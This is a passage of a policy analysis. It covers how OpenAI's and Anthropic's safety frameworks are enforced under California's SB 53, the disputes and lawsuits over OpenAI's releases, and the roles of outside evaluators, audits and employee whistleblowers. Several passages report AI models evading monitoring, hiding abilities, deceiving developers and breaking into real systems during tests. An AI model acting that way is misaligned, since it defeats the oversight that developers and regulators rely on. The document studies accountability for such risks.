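Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate compliance framework for these laws and kept their better-known frameworks voluntary. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". OpenAI expressly designates the new document as its framework under California law, so that is the one it has a legal duty to follow.

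The two texts share much of their wording. For example, Tier 3 for cyberattacks in the compliance framework closely matches the Critical level in the voluntary one. But they attach different consequences to these levels.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (enforceable under SB 53) |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model at the top level | OpenAI halts development until it has specified safeguards | No express halt; the model "may be approved" for continued development if the remaining risk is acceptable |
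| Releasing a dangerous model | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk | No release if the risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further measures sufficiently minimise it |
| A rival releases a similar model without safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, under conditions | No such exception |
| Loss of control over a model | No separate category | Three tiers, which OpenAI mostly calls "exploratory" |
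| Manipulation of people | Not covered since 2025 | Covered, but without tiers |
| Who approves a release | The chief executive or a delegate | Nobody named; refers to the Preparedness Framework |
| Changing the document | Leadership approves | Directors oversee material changes; OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days |

The promise to halt development appears only in the voluntary document, so OpenAI could probably withdraw it without breaking any law. The rule on releases is enforceable, but OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, so the attorney general would find it hard to prove a breach unless the company had ignored its own assessment.

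The compliance framework is broader in some respects, since it includes loss of control and manipulation, two of the risks the EU's Code specifies. It is narrower on internal deployment. OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has released and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the danger is that a model will get around human oversight. SB 53 requires companies to cover catastrophic risk from internal use generally and gives the evasion of oversight as one example. The compliance framework is only a public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI maintains for the EU, so European officials can ask for details that the public cannot see.

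SB 53 still applies indirectly to the voluntary Preparedness Framework. The law bans false statements about a company's management of catastrophic risk, whichever document describes it. OpenAI could stop following a rule in the Preparedness Framework, but it could face a penalty if it knowingly told the public that it was still following the rule. The compliance framework also refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for the details of deployment decisions, so the state could argue that OpenAI must follow those procedures too.

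Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It had endorsed the law, praising it for combining transparency with flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures. Gallagher finds the compliance framework much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), because it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause two months later, it changed the RSP, which it had not offered as its framework under the law.

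Gallagher concludes that Anthropic treated the law as "an exercise in minimizing its commitments". That is a fair description of the result, though any company with competent lawyers would be tempted to do the same. SB 53 penalises a company that promises a great deal and falls slightly short, but not one that promises little and keeps its word. If the law had made the whole RSP enforceable, Anthropic might have removed its more ambitious goals. Having two documents at least lets a company set goals it can't guarantee it will meet. The arrangement becomes misleading when the company cites the law as a reason to trust promises the law does not cover.

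### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The first public dispute over SB 53 began five weeks after the law took effect, before OpenAI had published its compliance framework. On 5 February 2026 the company released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it had treated as High for cybersecurity. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold but could not rule this out.

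The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI then failed to apply one of the protections its Preparedness Framework required for such a model. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) describes this protection as "safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment". These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers, hides its abilities or works against their intentions. If the framework required them and OpenAI did not apply them, the company broke its own rule and, the Midas Project argued, state law.

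OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if a model had High cyber ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the company called its framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the system card. OpenAI said its tests and the judgement of experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, showed that the model lacked this autonomy.

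OpenAI's distinction makes some sense, since a model that cannot pursue a plan for long has less opportunity to carry out sabotage. But Nathan Calvin of Encode, who read the documents, did not find them ambiguous. According to Gallagher, neither did Mowshowitz or Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher. OpenAI also published its interpretation together with the model it affected. The Midas Project argued that if OpenAI knew its rule was unclear, it should have clarified it before the release.

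OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the model's two abilities in opposite ways. It could not rule out High cyber ability, so it assumed the model had it. It also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, but it relied on indirect tests and concluded that the model lacked that ability. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy, even its own reading of the framework would have required the safeguards.

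To win a case, the attorney general would have to show that the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 at the time, and that OpenAI had misread it. Good faith might not be a complete defence. The law's exception for honest, reasonable statements could protect what OpenAI wrote about its compliance, but there is no such exception for failing to follow the framework.

The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding on the allegation had become public by December 2026. In July, after the Hugging Face incident, experts asked whether the company had properly implemented the same safeguards.

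A numerical rule would have been easier to enforce. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent, and argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force then. A company that did the same now would find it much harder to claim that its rule was ambiguous, so its lawyers have a reason to keep numbers out of the compliance framework.

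### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project made a second allegation, this time under the compliance framework. OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that none of the system cards assigned its model a tier in any of the framework's four categories. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

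For cyberattacks, OpenAI may have omitted little more than a label, because it published Astra's Critical rating and the definition of Tier 3 is nearly the same. The omission is more serious for loss of control, since the Preparedness Framework has no equivalent rating. If OpenAI assessed that risk under its compliance framework, SB 53 required it to publish a summary of the results. If it didn't assess the risk, it may not have followed the framework.

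OpenAI could defend itself by pointing to the wording of its framework, which commits it to estimating risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and does not expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. OpenAI also reported some relevant evidence about Astra, including that the model could sometimes evade monitoring when told to. A court might accept this as a summary of an assessment, but readers would then have to work out for themselves which tier the evidence supported.

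### California takes OpenAI to court

California's first major action against OpenAI over the safety of its frontier models followed the Hugging Face intrusion. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the intrusion in August 2026. On 29 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Bonta also told an audience that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

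In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). He also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" in the suit (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). The court has not yet ruled on these allegations.

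Public nuisance, a legal claim much older than SB 53, covers conduct that harms a community at large. Californian cities and counties used it against makers of lead paint, who agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. A state that wins such a case can ask the court to order the defendant to remove the danger. The claim does not depend on how OpenAI worded its framework, so it could apply to conduct that the company never promised to avoid. But the state has to convince a court that OpenAI's testing endangered the public, which is harder than showing that the company skipped a step it had promised to take.

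The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was also likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers, according to reports mentioned by Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

### Can customers and investors rely on a safety claim?

Consumer law can apply to a false safety claim even if the company made the underlying promise voluntarily. The FTC and the states can act against deceptive business practices, and the FTC has long treated breaking a published privacy policy as deception. The same reasoning could apply to a company that advertises a safety test it never ran. The states that sued OpenAI in October rely on consumer law of this kind. A vague claim, such as "we take safety seriously", is much harder to challenge than a specific one.

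Securities law protects investors from materially false or misleading statements when they buy shares. Anthropic stated in the prospectus for its share sale that it had met the threshold for automated research, so investors could sue if that statement was false and they lost money because of it. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties. Neither law would stop Anthropic from abandoning a safety rule, as long as it told investors and customers the truth.

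### The White House accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the White House on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that, besides outside audits and board reviews, the accord asks companies to monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, make sure the models do not hack other systems, and have an internal team check these controls. An independent committee of directors should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

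The accord goes further on outside assessment than SB 53, which requires a company only to describe how it uses third parties. But it has no legal force, and its one-page text specifies neither how independent an auditor must be nor what happens after a bad report. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*". Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

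A company could make its part of the accord enforceable by copying it into its compliance framework. SB 53 would then require the company to use the auditor it had promised. Even without this step, a company that falsely claimed to have passed an independent audit could face action under consumer law or under SB 53's ban on false statements.

In August, the government and leading developers agreed on a separate, voluntary arrangement for reviewing frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan 2026) indicates that the rules are not public, so outsiders cannot tell what the companies agreed to or whether they are doing it.

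### Proposals for stronger laws

Both leading companies have asked for more regulation. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI urged California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In November, Amodei proposed a federal law consisting of risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and measures to pace development at the frontier. The speed limits would go well beyond SB 53 because they would restrict what a company could do even if its own framework allowed it.

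In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them. Companies that released a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

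A federal law could also weaken the existing rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws. Gallagher notes that the recommendations included no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress followed them as written, American developers would again be free to ignore their frameworks, except where consumer law, securities law or European rules prevented it.

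People who want stronger rules disagree about who should write them. Gallagher reports the view of Dean Ball, a policy analyst, that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to set good technical standards. Gallagher agrees that legislators should not write the standards, but she does not want the companies to write them either. She points to American accounting, where a specialist non-profit sets the rules under the supervision of a federal regulator. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version for AI in which the government would choose the outcomes and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them. Under either model, a company could no longer reduce its legal duties by writing a less detailed document.

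## How can outsiders check that a framework is followed?

A legal duty to follow a framework has little effect unless somebody notices when a company violates the framework. Outsiders can read what the company publishes, test its models, review its internal documents or work in its offices. Each option gives them more evidence than the last but makes them more dependent on the company, which chooses whom to admit and keeps some control over what they publish. Employees usually know more than any visitor, but speaking out is riskier for them.

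### Checking a system card against its framework

Anyone with the time can compare a system card with the framework behind it, and non-profits such as the Midas Project do so without the companies' permission. The system card for GPT-5.3-Codex led to the Midas Project's first allegation against OpenAI. The table compares that card with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Question | What the framework requires | What OpenAI disclosed | What a reader cannot verify |
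|---|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI state the level? | A rating in each of three fields | High for cybersecurity, as a precaution; High for biology and chemistry; below High for self-improvement | How close the model came to the next level |
| Did it give evidence? | Automated tests, then a judgement based on all the evidence | Results of cybersecurity tests, which it called inconclusive | Whether it chose its indicative scores before seeing the results |
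| Do the safeguards match the level? | Protections that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, including safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use | Monitoring, action against suspicious accounts, and special access for vetted security specialists; it argued that the internal safeguards did not apply | How many attacks the monitoring misses, and whether the model really lacked long-range autonomy |
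| Did it name the decider? | Leadership decides, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | No individual | What the SAG recommended, and whether leadership agreed |
| Did it act in time? | Sufficient safeguards before release | A card on the day of release | When staff began using the model, and with what protections |

OpenAI passes the check on its risk rating, and it published the system card on time. The weak point is its safeguards for internal use, which the Midas Project identified using only public documents. Those documents aren't enough to settle the dispute. Someone would also have to read the autonomy tests and the reasoning of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG).

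When OpenAI launched the model, it said that its engineers had used early versions to debug the model's own training, so the risk from internal use began before the system card was published. Outsiders can tell when a company omits something it promised to publish, but they have to trust the company about most of what happened before the release.

### Testing the model itself

An outside tester can check a company's claims about what a model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, using the kind of remote access that software developers have. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success in an open-ended research task.

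METR could not establish the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities because its test had too few tasks hard enough for the model to fail. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement on earlier trends and a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, so even this outside assessment relied partly on the company's account.

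Testers can also miss abilities that appear only when a model works with other software. Irene Solaiman, chief policy officer of Hugging Face, made this point at a conference in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). She said a better "harness", the software that lets a model use tools and carry out a task, could make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. She also said that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require access to the model's weights.

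METR depends on donors for money and on the companies for access. METR's *Updates* page records commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and its home page lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as having supplied access and tokens (use of their models). An evaluator funded this way can publish an unwelcome result without losing funding from the company it tested. But a company that dislikes the result can refuse access to its next model. A remote test also would not show whether the right person approved the release.

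### Anthropic's annual compliance review

Under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic commissions and pays for a roughly annual outside review that covers only procedure. This review should establish whether the right person approved a release. For example, a reviewer could check that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) both approved a Risk Report and that the directors then received it with the staff's comments.

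Of the four lapses that Anthropic reported in October 2024, an outside reviewer would easily find the late evaluations, and perhaps the tasks that staff had replaced without amending the policy. But only a specialist would notice the weak elicitation, which mattered more.

Anthropic has promised these reviews since October 2024, yet no result appears to be public. Confidentiality is a poor reason to withhold the results, because a list of required steps showing which ones the company completed on time would reveal almost nothing about how to build a model. Until Anthropic publishes a result, outsiders know about its procedural failures mainly from its own announcements.

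### The August 2026 Risk Report

Risk Reports cover the substance that a compliance review leaves out. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, sets out the company's argument about misalignment in eight claims. These include that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from the kinds of misalignment it knows about. The report also describes the review before internal deployment, lists ways the argument could be wrong, and includes an assessment of it by Claude, Anthropic's own model.

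The report included information unfavorable to Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It disclosed an unreleased model, Model 2, that it had no plans to sell. It also admitted that its classifiers against biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

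No outsider could have found that gap by reading the system cards, which described the protections Anthropic believed it had. Claude Opus 4's threshold led Anthropic to add the classifiers and so changed what the company did for its customers, but for eleven months nobody corrected the omission for a large group of other users.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he was sceptical of these reports but has changed his mind. He found some of the new information alarming but gave Anthropic credit for revealing faults it did not have to disclose. His improved opinion depends on the company not "silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the public version cannot check.

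Anthropic redacted parts of its earlier report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and gave two reasons. It said that some passages would directly help people misuse a model, and that others would reveal commercial secrets without enough public benefit to justify it. Both reasons are legitimate, but Anthropic itself judges how much the public would benefit.

One difference between the public and private versions of the August report is hard to defend on either ground. The public version said that research had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Publishing that sentence would have let policymakers see that Anthropic was unsure whether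 it had reached one of its own thresholds, without revealing any research technique to competitors.

### When must an outsider review the report?

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report only in certain circumstances. When the company introduced the reports in February 2026, it said that its models at the time did not yet require one. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand a review, and the Trust must approve the reviewers. Its approval matters because a company that picks its own reviewer can pick a lenient one.

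Anthropic commissioned reviews even when they were voluntary. Its next Risk Report, due by February 2027, will be the first since the company determined that it had met its threshold for automated research. The report should show whether a mandatory review differs from the voluntary ones.

### What METR accepted and what it disputed

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. For the first, a pilot report on sabotage, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees (METR, 2025). Anthropic also asked METR and an internal stress-testing team whether its redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). This check is valuable because the public cannot judge a redaction without seeing the redacted text.

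METR's review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report followed in March 2026. METR (2026) worked from an unredacted copy and thought that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly. METR later said the copy contained five passages that the public version lacked. METR also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR was more critical in May, when it reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) objected that the survey had a small sample, coarse questions and poor framing, and that respondents to similar surveys in METR's own research had misjudged their productivity. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". More seriously, Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly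 speed up research before it could do all of it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but by May it also had its own test results, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

The review also led to changes. METR published one review of the original report and another of a version with the revisions it expected Anthropic to make. But Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, three months earlier, so the review came too late to influence that release, though it could improve the next assessment.

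METR's work on the August report was more extensive. Brinsa reports that from 12 August to 29 October METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and spoke to researchers who could explain them. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though it gave METR more than it had expected.

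This access showed how uncertain the estimates were. METR's main analysis found that scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. In informal polls on Slack, staff said AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these answers little weight, because researchers who work faster may still have to wait for a training run to finish.

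In its November review, as in May, METR accepted that the risk was low but disputed part of the argument. This time it disputed whether the models were still below the threshold for automated research. The risk may really have been low, or reviewers may find it easier to criticise an argument than to call a partner's product dangerous. Readers can judge only by examining the reasons, and many of those were missing in November.

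### Who controls what METR publishes?

The terms of METR's two autumn reviews differed. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither. METR made small changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept its conclusions. The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight because they used only the internal version of the Risk Report.

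For the November work, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers when it did so and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

Sam McCandlish, who according to Brinsa is the RSO again, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. For a company worried about racing, not speeding up other laboratories is a safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR reported his reasons without endorsing them, and said that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

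An outsider's request for records can be useful even before the review begins. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests and reported three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. While assembling records for METR in August, it found a set that its search had missed, which included evidence of a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed, which covered about 481 million records and found nothing else as severe. Anthropic discovered the fourth incident itself, but it might not have looked at those records again if it hadn't had to give them to METR.

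### Evaluators with an employee's access

In September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic on a continuing basis. The company announced the first such arrangement, with the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will attack and evaluate models, assess their alignment and test the safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

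Embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic says they can follow a model through training, observe the decisions about it, question staff and report incidents. If OpenAI admitted them on similar terms, they could fill several gaps in the GPT-5.3-Codex table. For example, they could find out when staff first used a model and compare that date with the date of its safety review, instead of relying on the company's summary months later.

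Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun similar work. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at the company and can use its internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, as an evaluator and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face.

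METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories agreed beforehand, but it decides which facts belong in them. Suppose METR discovered that staff had used a powerful model for two weeks before its safety review. If Anthropic treated the dates as a commercial secret, METR might be able to report the breach but not how long it lasted. An independent arbitrator could settle such disputes without making the information public.

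Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank cannot send its examiners away, and their agency can order it to change what it does. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can only report. It does have more freedom to tell the public what it finds than bank examiners, who generally keep their findings confidential. Its influence will therefore depend heavily on those redaction decisions.

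### Can the company choose and pay its own examiner?

Anthropic said in its October announcement that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture fits this description poorly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work and that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product.

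Accenture's fee is probably a smaller conflict of interest than the money it makes helping other businesses adopt Claude. Even if Accenture received Anthropic's whole $1 billion, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3 per cent of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use Claude. A finding that Claude was unsafe would embarrass Anthropic and make Accenture's own services harder to sell.

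Accounting firms have had this conflict of interest before. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning even more from it as a consultant, and failed to expose the fraud that destroyed both firms. The United States then barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. A similar rule would probably exclude Accenture, which Anthropic chose partly for its knowledge of how businesses use AI.

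Anthropic acknowledges the problem with payment and says that pooled or government money would be better, but that neither exists yet. It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. If every developer contributed to a common fund according to its size, an evaluator could criticise one company without losing its income, as long as the companies did not control the fund.

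METR's personal ties to AI companies are closer than its financial ones. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR might have to withdraw if it were held to accountants' standards, and adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

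The essay appeared a month before Anthropic announced METR's terms, and METR's work since then weakens the objection that friendships would bias the reviewer. METR wrote that Anthropic might already have crossed a threshold just as the company was preparing to sell shares, which a reviewer biased by friendship would have been unlikely to do. The objections about staff and authority are stronger. Six people cannot follow every decision at a company with thousands of employees, and Anthropic could end the arrangement after a critical report.

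Giving outsiders so much access also creates a security risk, which companies can fairly raise as an objection. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems. It believed they had not reached any sensitive information. An evaluator that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, so wider access will require better security at the evaluators too.

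### What OpenAI, Google and others have allowed

Other companies have given outsiders access mostly for particular projects. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot that METR ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might operate outside their developers' control. METR said the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

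Unlike the separate Anthropic reviews, an assessment that asks four companies the same questions over the same period lets readers compare them. A company that refuses a request its competitors accept also has to explain why. But a one-month assessment goes out of date quickly when companies release models every few weeks.

OpenAI has also accepted narrower reviews. In 2025 METR examined its methods for testing the risks of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, and published its recommendations together with OpenAI's response. In 2026 one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent three weeks testing how well OpenAI monitors its internal agents. METR also briefly investigated the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face incident.

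These projects can reveal a great deal about one system, and OpenAI changed its monitoring after the last review of it. But they do not give an evaluator a continuing right to ask whether leadership followed the SAG's advice on the next release. Under the White House accord, six companies promised outside auditors by the end of December. Those auditors could ask about this if the companies give them a broad enough task.

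### A proposal for proper audits

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) describes a more permanent system. It defines an audit as "rigorous third-party verification" of a developer's safety and security claims, and an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor must have deep and secure access to information that the public cannot see.

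They want auditors to examine whole companies, because a model's test results show only part of the risk. A model with excellent filters is still dangerous if a thief can copy its weights, or if staff use it internally without the filters. The audit would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. The frameworks are narrower and leave out most everyday harms.

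The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which measure how confident readers can be in an audit rather than how dangerous a model is.

- *AAL-1* is the best that current practice offers. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and mostly examines a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI generally.
- *AAL-2* requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader look at the company's risks. They recommend it as the next goal for the leading developers.
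- *AAL-3* takes still less for granted and covers more of the company's systems and processes. It is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- *AAL-4*, also not yet feasible, would let the auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

METR's November assessment probably falls between the first two levels. It used a lot of private evidence, but it covered one kind of risk and depended on records that Anthropic supplied. Anthropic appears to have cooperated, and nobody has suggested that it falsified anything. The higher levels are meant to let readers rely on an assessment without assuming that the company was cooperative and honest.

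An audit can also become obsolete. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and want the finding to lapse when those conditions change. If a company replaces a filter after an auditor approves it, the company should no longer be able to advertise that approval. They suggest combining occasional deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with automated checks of things that change daily and extra reviews after incidents.

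Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" for AI, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to inspect and discipline financial auditors. The AI body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need final approval from the government. Brundage and colleagues would also require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit work and jobs in the industry.

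Financial reform offers a partial solution to the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own evaluators. Listed American companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors must hire them, so executives cannot easily replace a critical firm. Similarly, Anthropic's trust must approve the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. Anthropic could also let the trust approve embedded evaluators and block their dismissal.

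Evaluators inside an AI company will be well placed to see problems, but that helps only if their careers do not depend on the company. In aviation, the American regulator has long authorised some Boeing employees to check aircraft on its behalf, because they know the designs best. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, a congressional investigation found that some of these employees had failed to pass important concerns on to the regulator. Congress then gave the regulator more say in who could hold the role.

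The proposal's contributors, not all of whom endorse every claim, include staff of METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions. These organizations test or certify products and could gain work from an audit requirement. That is a reason to look closely at how large the new auditing industry needs to be, but it does not weaken the basic case for audits, because a company that grades itself has a greater conflict of interest than its auditors would.

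### Employees as witnesses

Staff can notice a broken rule without being asked to check for one. Under the RSP, Anthropic's employees can report a suspected breach anonymously. Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation, investigate the report and tell the board about serious cases. OpenAI's staff can report possible violations of the Preparedness Framework under the company's Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024, and can use an anonymous hotline.

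Employees can spot a false statement in a Risk Report only if they can read it, so Anthropic must share each unredacted report with at least 200 of them. This is a narrower promise than it made before July 2026, but 200 readers still make a lie hard to hide. If each reader had only a 1 per cent chance of spotting and reporting a false claim, and they acted independently, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. With 20 readers, it would be about 18 per cent.

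Real employees are less independent than this. They share managers, own shares in the company, and may each assume that a colleague has already complained. It also matters who the 200 are, since fifty people who ran the tests would probably catch more errors than several hundred who did not. OpenAI's staff have less information because they can ask only for summaries.

In 2024, contracts were the main obstacle to speaking publicly. That May, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Within a week, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's shares and released most former employees from the clause. In July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses and said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety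 concerns. Anthropic's RSP now prohibits non-disparagement terms that would stop staff from raising such concerns or from revealing that the terms exist.

OpenAI's reversal is the clearest case of a company correcting itself because of information from staff, but it took a press leak and concerned contracts rather than a model. There seems to be no public case in which a report through an official channel changed a rating or delayed a release. Companies may resolve such reports quietly, or employees may not trust the channels. If each company published the number of reports it received and upheld each year, that would help distinguish these explanations without identifying anyone.

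Bypassing a manager to raise concerns can be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in 2024, says he had sent directors a memo criticising the company's security and that OpenAI cited this when it fired him. OpenAI denied that it fired him for raising concerns. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but colleagues who heard both might hesitate to write a similar memo.

Most non-disparagement clauses have ended, but ordinary confidentiality agreements remain in place. A former employee can say that a company rushed its tests but may be unable to publish the test records that would prove it. Staff covered by California's whistleblower protections can more safely report the problem to the attorney general, who can demand the records from the company.
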